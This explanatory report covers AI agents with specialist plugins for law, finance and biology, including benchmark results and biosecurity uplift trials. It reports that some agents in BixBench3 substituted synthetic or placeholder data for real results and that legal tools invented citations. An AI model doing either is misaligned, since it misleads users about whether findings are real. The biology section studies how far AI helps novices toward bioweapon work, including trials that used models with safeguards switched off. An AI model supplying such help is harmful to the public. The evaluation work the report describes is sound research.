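# Risks of General-Purpose AI Agents with Plugins for Law, Finance and Biology

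## How a plugin makes a general AI agent act as a specialist

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. For example, an agent given a contract can open it, look through a folder for earlier deals with the same supplier, write a marked-up draft and save it, whereas a chatbot would reply with text. The large AI companies sell general-purpose agents. Anthropic's Claude Cowork does nearly any sort of office work. OpenAI's Codex started as a programming tool and has since spread to other work.

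A plugin is an installable bundle of instructions, data connections, commands and helper agents that adapts a general agent to one kind of work. Anthropic released its first batch for Cowork in January 2026, and OpenAI and Microsoft released their own within the year. Many of these plugins are for everyday business work such as sales or customer support. Others are for law, finance and biology research, where a mistake or a malicious user can hurt people who have never used the software.

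### The parts of a plugin

A plugin changes what the model reads before it starts and which programs it can use, without retraining the model. Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins*, the post that launched the format, lists four parts: skills, connectors, slash commands and sub-agents.

A skill is a written set of instructions and know-how that the agent loads when a task calls for it. It is mostly ordinary prose with headings and bullet points, and a lawyer could read a legal one without help. The agent picks a skill by matching it to the user's request, so the user does not need to know the skill exists. Users can also start a workflow by hand with a command, which they enter by typing a slash and a name. Anthropic now shows commands and skills in the same menu, and users see less difference between them than before.

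A connector lets the agent read from or act on an outside database or program, such as a company's email, its store of signed contracts or a library of scientific papers. Anthropic's connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that saves developers from writing a separate connector for every pairing of agent and program.

Helper agents, which Anthropic calls sub-agents, work separately on part of a larger job for the main agent. Many plugins don't use them. Anthropic's first legal plugin had five commands, six skills and no helper agents, according to the file list in its guide, *Legal Productivity Plugin*. According to Anthropic's *Use plugins in Claude*, skills and commands work in an ordinary chat window, but helper agents run only in Cowork and in Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

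### A supplier's contract, from request to finished review

Suppose a company wants to subscribe to business software and the supplier sends its standard contract. The company's lawyer opens Cowork, types the command for contract review and attaches the file. The agent then loads Anthropic's *review-contract* skill, which lays out the job in eight steps.

After receiving the contract, the agent asks the lawyer which side the company is on, when the deal must close, whether anything needs special attention, and what the business background is. The lawyer might answer that the company is the customer, wants to sign by the end of the quarter, and is most worried about data protection and liability.

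Next the agent looks for the company's playbook, a file where the legal team records the terms it prefers, the range it will accept and the terms that a senior lawyer must see. Most of what makes the review specific to the company is in this file. If the agent finds no playbook, it offers to help write one or to review the contract against general commercial standards, in which case it must label the review as generic. Anthropic supplies a sample playbook, but the *Legal Productivity Plugin* guide warns that the sample's positions reflect American law and practice, and that users elsewhere must rewrite it before relying on the analysis.

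The agent reads the whole contract before it flags anything because, according to the skill, clauses interact. A broad limit on liability in one clause, for example, may reduce the risk from a promise in another that looks alarming on its own. The agent then checks at least twelve kinds of clause, including liability, data protection, insurance and payment, and rates each departure from the playbook green, yellow or red.

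For example, a liability cap limits what the supplier would have to pay if things went wrong. If the playbook asks for a cap of 12 months of fees and the contract offers 18, the clause is green and the agent only notes it. A cap of six months is yellow, so the agent drafts replacement wording, adds a fallback in case the supplier refuses, and estimates what accepting the clause as it stands would cost the business. A contract with no cap is red and goes to a senior lawyer. This last rule shows how much the skill leaves to the model. Unlimited liability is risky for a supplier but often suits a customer, and the skill's list of red examples does not distinguish between the two cases. The skill relies on an earlier, more general instruction to keep the user's side in mind.

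For every yellow or red clause, the agent writes a redline, which is a proposed change shown against the original wording, and a short justification that the company can show the supplier. It then writes a summary for the business that covers the three biggest issues, what to insist on and what to trade away. It recommends an approval route only if the company has connected its contract-management system.

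The lawyer gets a structured document and may save an afternoon of work. None of the eight steps has the agent check its own reading against the contract, so a person has to do that. The skill's instructions require the agent to remind the user every time that a qualified lawyer should review the analysis. They also describe the agent's work as not legal advice, a description that licensing law may or may not accept.

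### Know-how, data, tools and authority

A plugin can give an agent four things it lacked before: know-how, data, tools and authority to act. To judge risk, it is more useful to consider which of these a plugin adds than whether it packages them as skills or connectors.

In the contract review, the know-how is the eight steps and the traffic-light rules. The data are the contract, the playbook and any earlier agreements the agent can find. The tools are the programs that read and edit the documents. Authority is what the agent may do in the company's name. The plugin gives the agent very little authority, because the agent recommends an approval route but a person still decides whether to send anything.

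Some plugins let an agent change records as well as read them. *Yesterday Came OpenAI's Launch Into Legal*, by the legal journalist Ambrogi (2026), lists a dozen plugins that software companies built for ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The one for CourtListener, a database of American legal material, is for research. The one for Intapp Celeste can also create and update records, and the one for Relativity, a system for handling evidence in lawsuits, can set up whole workspaces. The word "plugin" therefore covers both tools whose errors only put bad text on a screen and tools whose errors change a firm's files.

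An agent's access to outside services comes mostly from the user's own accounts. Anthropic explains in its documentation that a connector uses whatever account the user has connected, so an agent working for a senior partner may be able to open files that a trainee's agent cannot. A plugin's skills, which supply the specialist know-how, load whether or not the user connects anything. Anthropic's pages differ on whether installing a plugin can also connect it to outside services. Anthropic states in its Cowork guide that installation does not add any connector or sign the user in to one, but writes in its general plugin guide that on individual plans Claude may connect a plugin's connector at installation or ask the user to sign in. A careful user would check the connector list in either case.

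Some plugins include programs that run on the user's computer, and Anthropic warns that these have the same permissions as any other software there. In Cowork, the user chooses which folders and tools the agent can use, and the agent needs approval before it deletes anything, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork*. Users can also set it to show its plan and wait before any significant step. But they can schedule tasks to run unattended, and the same product page suggests handing over a whole folder of incoming contracts at once. A mistake in the playbook would then appear in every review.

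An agent can have some of the four without the others, as an example from finance shows. Anthropic's *Install financial services plugins for Cowork* describes free skills for valuing a company or drafting a memo to an investment committee, and connectors to data providers such as Morningstar, FactSet and Moody's. The data may need a separate subscription. Without one, the plugin's user gets an agent that can lay out a valuation the way an analyst would but must get the numbers elsewhere.

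### How the products arrived

OpenAI had tried plugins once before. It opened ChatGPT to outside services in March 2023 and retired the format the following year. Also in 2023, chemists built early specialist agents on GPT-4. ChemCrow gave the model a set of chemistry tools, and Coscientist planned experiments and ran them on laboratory equipment.

The current wave began on 30 January 2026, when Anthropic released 11 Cowork plugins that its staff had built for their own use. The plugins are open source, so anyone may read, copy and change the files. Teams could adapt them in plain language, without coding, according to Axios' *Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins*. Besides plugins for areas such as sales and marketing, the batch included a legal plugin for reviewing documents and flagging risks, a finance plugin for analysing accounts and building models, and a biology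 plugin for searching literature, analysing results and planning experiments. According to Anthropic's *Knowledge Work Plugins*, the biology plugin is meant to speed up early-stage research, and its connectors include PubMed, the index of medical papers, and Benchling, a program laboratories use to keep their records.

Investors noticed the legal plugin first. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Deeper Into Legal Work With Claude Updates* (2026) reports that shares in legal software companies tumbled in February on fears that Anthropic would take over their market. Because the plugin is a folder of text files, the drop makes more sense as a bet on what Anthropic would do next than as a reaction to the plugin itself.

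On 24 February Anthropic added ten plugins, five of them for finance: financial analysis, investment banking, equity research, private equity and wealth management. Anthropic's *Cowork and plugins for teams across the enterprise* (2026) describes the wealth management plugin as a way for advisers to analyse clients' portfolios and generate rebalancing recommendations "at scale". Anthropic worked on the February tools with outside firms, including the data provider FactSet, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Links AI Agent With Tools for Investment Banking, HR* (2026).

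On 16 April, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model built for life-science research, and a free Life Sciences plugin for Codex. It offered GPT-Rosalind only through trusted access, a scheme that gives vetted organisations a capability withheld from the public. The plugin's skills cover common jobs such as looking up a protein's structure or reviewing literature, and they reach more than 50 public databases and tools. Any user can run the plugin with OpenAI's general models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), but using it with GPT-Rosalind requires approval.

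On 12 May Anthropic made another release for legal work, with 12 plugins and more than 20 connectors. Each plugin covers one kind of practice or user, such as employment law, litigation or law students. It begins with a short interview about how the team works, so that the agent can record the team's playbook and chain of approval. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude per il settore legale* (2026), also describes a connector for people outside law firms. Courtroom5 offers guidance to people who go to court without a lawyer, who Anthropic says make up roughly 80% of those in civil cases.

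Google released a legal product in August, and OpenAI launched Astra for Law on 17 September. OpenAI built Astra for Law by adding a search index of American law and instructions for legal analysis to its existing model, GPT-6 Astra (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research*). The index covers more than 230 million web addresses. Astra for Law launched with 26 plugins from software companies and nine from lawyers and legal engineers. Those nine contain 47 skills in total. At first, only selected firms could use it.

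Microsoft released Copilot for Legal to Copilot customers worldwide on 15 October. It has more than 20 legal skills and works inside Word, where many lawyers already draft, so the agent's edits appear as ordinary tracked changes. In *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*, Ambrogi (2026) counts it as the fourth such product in five months and finds that all four have essentially the same design, which combines a set of legal skills or agents with connectors to the specialist software lawyers already use.

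### Why the three fields raise different problems

In law and finance, the main worry is frequent ordinary mistakes. Riley reports that OpenAI tested Astra for Law on 200 legal research questions, with the model set to its highest reasoning effort, and its answers passed the overall correctness check on 54% of them. The test rewards finding the right legal authority and the right passage inside it, which is harder than checking a routine contract, so the 46% failure rate does not measure the error rate of everyday legal work. Microsoft has published a figure closer to daily practice. According to Ambrogi, early users of its contract tool kept roughly seven in ten of the edits it suggested. Lawyers may reject an edit because of taste or tactics, so that figure does not measure errors either. Still, both figures suggest that a user who accepts everything will accept a fair number of bad suggestions.

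Law and finance also reserve some work for people who hold a licence. When a lawyer receives a plugin's contract review, the lawyer answers for the result. No licensed professional does so when a shop owner uses the same plugin without a lawyer, or when a saver uses the wealth-management plugin to manage a pension. Anthropic wrote the wealth-management plugin for advisers, but it published the files openly, and people can install them without proving they hold a licence.

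Biology differs because much of its research is dual-use, meaning it can be used for good or harm. Work on how a disease spreads can help a vaccine developer, and some of it could help a person who wants to cause an outbreak. Very few people want to do this, so the concern is a rare event with a very large toll. A low error rate does not reduce this risk, since a more accurate agent would also be more useful to someone planning an outbreak.

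In law and finance, the standard safeguard is to have a qualified professional review the output, and Anthropic includes that advice with its plugins in both fields. Review works when the user wants a correct and lawful result but does not stop a user who intends harm, so in biology the restrictions have to come from the developer or someone else outside the conversation. In April, OpenAI chose to vet the organisations that get GPT-Rosalind but leave the plugin open to everyone.

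## How much specialist tools improve an agent's work

OpenAI's open release of its biology plugin makes most sense if the plugin adds little dangerous ability. To measure how much a plugin adds, a tester has to give the same model the same tasks with and without the plugin. A high score with the plugin doesn't show that the plugin helped, because the model might have done as well without it.

Few published tests compare an agent's work with and without specialist tools. Most give every model the same tools and rank the models. Three tests from 2026 come closer, but each varied only part of what a plugin contains. One varied written skills, and the other two varied search and other general tools.

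### The same model with and without help

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested written skills on 87 tasks from eight fields. Each task came with skills that cover that class of problem but do not contain the answer. The study tested 18 pairings of a model with the software that turns it into an agent, with three attempts planned at each task with the skills and three without. The average pass rate was 33.9% without the skills and 50.5% with them. All 18 pairings improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

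The gain varied across the eight fields tested, which did not include law. With skills, the pass rate on 14 natural-science tasks rose from 42.0% to 70.8%, the largest improvement of any field. On nine tasks in finance and economics it rose from 19.1% to 33.3%, so agents with skills still failed two attempts in three.

Skills can also make an agent's work worse. Agents did worse with them on 13 of the 87 tasks, in some cases because the skill prescribed a complicated procedure where a simpler one would have worked. Compact skills added 19.0 points on average, while the most exhaustive ones added 0.7. When agents wrote their own skills before starting, they scored 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills, so lawyers have reason to check carefully any playbook that an agent has helped to write.

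An office would probably see a smaller gain than 16.6 points. Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, which raised the average gain. They also gave the agent only the skills meant for each task. An agent at work has to choose from everything the user has installed, and it may load the wrong skill or none. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore treat results with hand-picked skills as an upper bound in *SkillBuffBench*. They have designed a test in which the agent also has to find the right skill in a library, but they had not published results as of November 2026.

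The best evidence on data and tools comes from law. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 413 questions about American law. The agents could search the web and the CourtListener database and read what they found. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 42.9% of the questions fully correctly with these tools and 8.7% without them. Across all 13 models, removing the tools lowered scores by an average of 22.5 percentage points.

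Some of that loss may have occurred because the models without tools also had to answer in a single step, instead of working for up to three hours. Still, the weakest model with tools (12.6%) beat the strongest without them, so a cheap model that can look up the law seems to do better legal research than an expensive one working from memory.

### Biology: finding papers, analysing data and designing proteins

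Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *LABBench2*, using more than 1,900 biology research tasks, such as finding a fact in a paper or spotting an error in a laboratory procedure. They tested models alone, then with web search and the ability to run code. The tools helped a lot with finding information in papers, patents and clinical trial records, but much less with tasks that used specialised scientific databases, which remained among the hardest. Biology plugins connect agents to such databases, so they might close some of that gap, but the study didn't test this because it used only general tools.

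OpenAI's published scores for GPT-Rosalind, a model built for biology, compare it with other models, so they don't show what the free plugin adds to an ordinary model. OpenAI reports that GPT-Rosalind had the highest published score on BixBench, which tests how well agents analyse biological data. Some BixBench tasks involve reproducing a published analysis and others require a new one, according to the *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026). On LABBench2, GPT-Rosalind beat the general-purpose GPT-5.4 on six of 11 kinds of task but had no advantage on the other five. The biggest improvement was in planning a routine piece of DNA assembly from start to finish, for which LABBench2 has only 14 scenarios.

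OpenAI also tested GPT-Rosalind with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. The model had to predict how RNA sequences would behave and generate new ones. Dyno used unpublished sequences, so the model could not have seen the answers in training. OpenAI compared the results with 57 past scores from human experts. The model's best submission out of ten ranked above the 95th percentile of the experts on prediction and at about the 84th percentile on generation.

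Taking the best of ten attempts can make an average performer look outstanding. If a system were exactly as good as those experts, and each attempt were a random draw from their scores, a single attempt would land on average at the 50th percentile and the best of ten at about the 91st. The best of ten would beat the 95th percentile four times in ten. By this comparison, the prediction result is good but not extraordinary, and the generation result is slightly below what an average expert would get with ten tries. The comparison is rough because one model's attempts probably resemble each other more than the work of 57 people does, which would make extra attempts less helpful. OpenAI's announcement gives neither a single-attempt score nor the number of tries behind each human score, so readers can't tell from it where a single attempt would rank.

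Anthropic's protein-design work provides stronger evidence because outside laboratories made and tested every design. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) asked two Claude models to design small proteins that attach to a chosen target, an early step in developing some drugs. Claude ran open-source design models on rented computers and made the design decisions itself. Each campaign had a limit of 24 hours and $10,000 of computing for a single target, or 48 hours and $50,000 for many targets at once. The budget did not include laboratory work, and Claude's own usage had no limit.

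Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that 354 of Claude's 1,320 protein designs (27%) attached to their targets. Claude succeeded against 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable measurements. The rate was highest, at 35.1%, when the model Mythos Preview worked on one target at a time. Anthropic puts the typical rate at 10% to 15%, but it calculated that range from a public collection of other people's designs, which covers different targets and methods. A closer comparison is possible for one target that had been the subject of an open competition. Of Claude's 90 designs for that target, 28 attached, compared with 9 of 245 competition entries.

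These results show what the whole system can do, but not how much Claude, the design models or the instructions each contributed. The instructions were about 16,000 words long and explained what an expert knows about running such a campaign, so they worked much like a very long skill. Shanehsazzadeh did not test Claude without them, or give a human expert the same tools and budget. Adaptyv, one of the two laboratories that tested the designs, says the work needs three layers: a general model to plan, specialist models to design and a laboratory to measure. Other trials address whether such a system would help an untrained person at a laboratory bench.

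Agents do less well when they have to carry out a whole study. In *BixBench3*, Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the raw data from 20 published studies, told them which methods to use and graded 138 results against the originals. The best model, GPT 5.6 Sol, reproduced 48% of the results closely enough to keep their scientific meaning. Models averaged 36% on studies with less than 100 gigabytes of data and 10% on larger ones. The worst runs often stopped early or repeated a failing step. Some used synthetic or placeholder data, which is probably the most dangerous fault because a hurried reader could mistake the output for a real finding.

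### Law: fewer invented cases, more missing pieces

Invented citations were the first fault of legal AI to become widely known, and courts have sanctioned lawyers who filed them. Drozdov and colleagues cite two studies that first appeared in 2024. Magesh and colleagues found that commercial legal research tools made false statements or cited sources that did not support their claims on 17% to 33% of queries. Dahl and colleagues found that general-purpose models made up legal authority far more often.

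*Legal Research Bench* suggests that omissions are now a larger problem than bad citations. Practising lawyers wrote a checklist for each question, averaging nine items, and an answer counted as correct only if it met every item and its citations were sound. In 4.3% of runs, the answer met the whole checklist and failed only because a cited link was broken or led to the wrong authority. The full rate of bad citations may be higher, since answers that failed for other reasons may also have contained some. Far more often, the agent left out a statute, a controlling case or a step in the reasoning. It did worst on questions where authorities conflict, getting 20.4% fully correct, compared with 29.9% of the rest.

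Drafting whole documents is harder still. In May 2026 Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, released a test with more than 1,200 tasks in 24 practice areas, according to LawSites. One task is to read the contracts of a company for sale, find every clause that a change of owner would trigger, and write a report for the buyer's team. *Parthenon Law* (2026) notes that the median task has 57 criteria, and an agent that misses any of them fails the task.

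*Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports Harvey's first results, in which the best model fully passed 7.1% of tasks. *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (Vals AI, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 27.08% by 19 November. Vals AI, which tests models, had repaired parts of the benchmark in between, so not all of the rise is progress.

*Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a third set of results, from a July run without Harvey's custom tools and document skills. Claude Fable 5 came first with 14.2%. Artificial Analysis also used different models, instructions and graders, so the difference between 14.2% and 27.08% does not measure how much the tools help. The set-up can affect scores a great deal. Claude Fable 5.2, a later version of the July winner, passed only 5% of tasks in Vals AI's November run.

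Grupen and colleagues also found that agents that checked a draft and then changed it scored 1.5 points higher on average than others, a large difference when the best model scored 7.1%. Agents that drafted without any later review scored 1.2 points lower. This does not prove that checking caused the improvement, because better agents may simply be more likely to check. Even so, the result suggests a simple addition to Anthropic's contract-review skill, a step in which the agent checks and corrects its own draft.

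### Finance: good at finding figures, poor at building models

Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) tests agents on questions that a junior analyst might get about public companies. In June 2026 the best model scored 57.86% with partial credit, and no model answered more than 46% of the questions perfectly. By the end of August the top partial-credit score had risen to 60.60%, according to *AI Financial Research Benchmarks*, a guide by AllMind, a company in the same market.

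The average combines very different scores on different tasks. The best models scored above 70% on summarising company filings and comparing earnings with forecasts. No model scored above 23% on building a financial model or on valuing a company from the prices paid in past takeovers. These two tasks require a long chain of calculations, so an early error carries through to the final number. They are also close to the work that Anthropic's investment-banking and private-equity plugins are meant to do. The newer GPT-6 Astra came first in *FinAutoRubric* (2026), a test built from 100 of analysts' own research questions, but it also fell well short of full marks.

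Some answers marked wrong are debatable. One question was whether a health insurer had owed its customers rebates in 2020 or 2025. The agent gave company-wide ratios of medical costs to premiums for both years and correctly judged which year came closer to triggering a rebate. But it also wrote that the insurer had paid rebates in both years, and the graders wanted a plain no. A specialist could defend the agent's point that insurers calculate these rebates state by state, but an analyst who wanted the company-wide answer would still have had to search for it in a long reply.

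### Why a good average is not enough for a single case

Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria in Harvey's test and fully passed 27% of the tasks. On a task with 57 criteria, a 96.3% success rate means about two misses. If misses were random, the chance of having none on such a task would be about 12% (0.963^57). The actual pass rate is higher, probably because misses cluster in the harder tasks and some tasks have fewer criteria. A law firm that ran 100 tasks like these would get about 73 documents with something missing or wrong, and it would have to check all 100 to find them.

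Strict grading makes agents look worse than they are. If a grader wrongly failed 1% of the criteria that an answer had met, a flawless answer to a task with 57 criteria would pass only 56% of the time. Vals AI also reports that Harvey removed 17 criteria that no agent could have satisfied. But many failures are serious. In *Legal Research Bench*, about 41% of the failed answers missed at least one of the items that lawyers had weighted most heavily, such as the central legal conclusion.

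Failures matter less when the user can tell good results from bad. Claude's protein designs failed 73% of the time, but a drug researcher would still find them useful because a laboratory can test 30 designs and keep the ones that work. A client with one contract gets only one review, and has no comparable way to check it except by paying a lawyer to read the contract again.

The average may also be based on cases unlike the user's own. Across the 13 models in *Legal Research Bench*, agents fully answered 44.2% of health law questions but only 14.9% of family law questions, and the best model on family law reached 24.4%. The chance of getting a full answer about a custody dispute is therefore probably much lower than the headline score of 42.9%.

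## Whether AI agents with biology tools help people cause harm

How much an agent adds to the danger depends on what a would-be attacker lacks and how much of that the agent can supply. A drug company already has trained staff, a laboratory and materials, so an agent that helps it design a protein does not necessarily help an untrained person make something dangerous.

### What a harmful project would need

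Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, suggest measuring AI's help separately for finding information, planning experiments, solving problems, doing the physical work and recovering from failure. A harmful project would need all of these, plus materials and equipment.

An agent can supply much of the information and planning. It can read papers, compare methods and analyse data, and with a biology plugin it can search scientific databases. It can help solve problems if the user describes or photographs what went wrong. It cannot supply materials or equipment, and a person has to do the work by hand except in the few laboratories where software runs the machines. Much of that work depends on tacit knowledge, which means skills people learn through practice and find hard to write down, such as telling by eye whether cells are healthy.

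Every step has to succeed, so the steps an agent doesn't help with limit how much it can raise a group's overall chance of success. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group has a 50% chance of making a sound plan, a 20% chance of getting the materials and a 5% chance of doing the laboratory work correctly. If the steps are independent, the group's overall chance is 0.5%. An agent that made the plan perfect would raise it to only 1%, while one that raised the chance of correct laboratory work from 5% to 25% would raise it to 2.5%. Real steps are not independent and a group can try again, but the example shows why a high score on a planning test is weak evidence of how dangerous the whole project is.

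The gain also depends on the user. Chan and colleagues think people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Specialists mostly gain speed and breadth. A state programme may gain little relative to what it can already do, but a small improvement could matter more because the programme has the staff and equipment to use it.

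### How researchers measure uplift

Uplift is how much more a person can do with the AI than with the other resources available to them. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the improvement over public tools alone, such as a search engine. By this definition, a model that correctly repeats a textbook gives little uplift if the user could easily have found the textbook.

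Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains why a model might still be more useful than the internet. Online information is often contradictory or misleading, and a website cannot help a reader whose experiment has gone wrong.

The right comparison for a plugin is less obvious, because anyone can already use a general AI model and many of the databases that a biology plugin reaches are public. A trial that compares an agent and its plugin with internet access alone would measure their combined effect, not the plugin's alone.

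People use the word "uplift" loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main term, partly because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always show. In its threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic estimates uplift from what it saw users do, with no comparison group. Such an estimate is a judgement and deserves less weight than a controlled trial's result.

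### Novices in a real laboratory

By early 2025, AI models had begun to beat biologists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The research group Active Site then tested whether this knowledge would help an untrained person do laboratory work.

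*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The researchers randomly gave 77 people AI and the internet, and 76 the internet alone. The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone towards a stated goal, without written procedures, and had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

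The five tasks together modelled the work of producing a virus, and the main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Too few people in either group succeeded for this result to show that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the lower rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

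The smaller measures suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, just short of statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. An analysis chosen afterwards is weaker evidence than a planned one, but this one suggests that a fivefold improvement is unlikely for these users and these models.

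A fivefold improvement in laboratory performance would increase the danger by less than fivefold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated such an improvement, if a future repeat of the trial found one, with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is only opinion, but it fits the fact that causing an outbreak takes several hard steps, and better laboratory performance would help with only some of them.

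Participants' experience may explain why the models helped less than expected from their test scores. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave wrong answers on a task that required analysing DNA sequences and choosing materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

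The trial is also mixed evidence for the idea that a lack of tacit knowledge keeps novices out. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which was supposed to be hard without a teacher. In a 2024 Anthropic pilot with only eight people, everyone did surprisingly well at basic laboratory procedures, with or without Claude. Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis that argues trials like Active Site's understate the risk because people overrate the tacit knowledge barrier. But only nine of the 153 participants in Active Site's trial completed the full sequence, so novices can apparently learn some of the manual skills alone but rarely manage all the steps.

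The 5% to 7% success rates do not estimate a novice's chance of carrying out a real project. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. A person starting from nothing would probably do worse. But Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since newer models and added tools could help more.

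AI companies had a stake in the trial's result, and Anthropic co-sponsored the work through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum and another funder, the non-profit Sentinel Bio, each had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the trial's design. The researchers registered their main measure before the trial began.

### Novices on computer-based tasks

AI helped novices much more when the work was entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems relevant to security. Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and most did one longer task under just one of these conditions. The models again dated from around mid-2025.

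Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, so they still got about five in six answers wrong. They were about three and a half times as accurate with AI. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four problem sets where the two were compared. On practical virology questions, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts scored 22.2%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no AI, so these results do not show that a novice with a chatbot could replace a virologist.

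The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On a test of molecular biology, a model alone scored 49.2%, while novices who had AI scored 25.3%. The novices asked poor questions or didn't trust correct answers. An agent carries out more of the task itself, which leaves the user fewer chances to make these mistakes. A novice with an agent might therefore get closer to the model's own score than these participants did, though the study did not test that.

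AI did not help on every problem set. On a long virology exercise, the group without AI scored 58.2% and the group with it scored 53.4%. Both groups had received the key scientific paper in advance, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this removed much of AI's advantage, which would have been in finding the paper. The exercise was also missing an instruction, and the models sometimes refused to help, so the result is weak evidence.

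Zhang and colleagues are alarmed that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty with the models' safeguards. Some of these participants may have had difficulty without mentioning it, and developers have since tightened their restrictions. Still, the finding is evidence against the idea that safeguards in mid-2025 kept novices away from this material.

### Trials of written plans

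Other researchers ask people to write a plan for an attack, without carrying it out, and have specialists grade it. Chan and colleagues describe two early trials of this kind. In OpenAI's trial, which had 100 participants, GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement over internet access, and it was not statistically significant. They report that a trial by the research organisation RAND also found no significant difference.

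Later results conflict. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those using Claude 4 models without safeguards scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had far fewer critical failures. Gupta and colleagues, who work mainly at Amazon, ran a larger study of 527 non-experts, about 140 of them in the biology part, using a model that had not yet been released. They found no material uplift in biology. Of the four kinds of weapon they studied, only radiological weapons met their standard for material uplift.

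Under that strict standard, a specialist's rating had to rise by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scale, both when people used the model to write a plan from scratch and when they used it to improve one they already had. A smaller or less consistent benefit would have counted as no material uplift. Because Anthropic and Amazon also used different models and grading schemes, their results do not directly contradict each other.

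The Amazon study also shows that good advice does not necessarily produce uplift. Specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 19% of the biology plans, but the plans as a whole did not improve enough to pass the test. Also, a specialist can only guess from reading a plan whether its author could carry it out.

### What an agent with tools might change

None of these studies reports giving participants an agent with a biology plugin. In the laboratory trial and the computer-based study, participants used general-purpose models and had to decide what to ask, judge the answers and act on them themselves.

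A biology plugin could remove some of the errors that held back the models in the Active Site trial. The models did badly at analysing sequences and choosing materials, and biology plugins are designed to look things up in databases and run analysis programs. Tools do not automatically solve this, since general search and code helped little with specialised databases in *LABBench2*. Still, the trial probably understates what a current agent could do on the digital part of the work.

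Evidence that AI agents help with laboratory work comes mainly from people with training. Chan and colleagues describe CRISPR-GPT, a multi-agent system for planning gene-editing experiments, which junior researchers used to carry out successful experiments. This shows that the agents' advice can work, but the researchers already worked in a laboratory, and without a comparison group, the result does not show how much the agents helped.

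To settle the question, a trial would give some participants a current agent with a plugin, some the same agent without the plugin, and some only the internet. It would include people with a year or two of biology as well as novices. It would also need many more participants than Active Site had, unless the tasks were easier.

### The dispute over developers' risk assessments

Developers cannot wait for such a trial before releasing a model, so they make their own judgements. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026), Anthropic stated that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", which it defined as capabilities the person could not find elsewhere. According to the company, Fable 5 can beat experts on some highly complex biology tasks, so Anthropic had launched it with almost all biology requests blocked.

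The announcement gives the conclusion of Anthropic's tests but not the results. The conclusion may well be right, since Fable 5 is much newer than the models in the public trials, and those trials had already found large gains on computer-based work. But no published laboratory trial has tested Fable 5, so outsiders have to take the word "significant" largely on trust.

Anthropic judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, could not replace the rare expertise that a well-funded team would need to make a new kind of chemical or biological weapon. This is consistent with its view of Fable 5, which concerned a different danger. Anthropic already treats several of its models, including Mythos 5.1, as able to give significant help with known weapons to people with only basic technical training.

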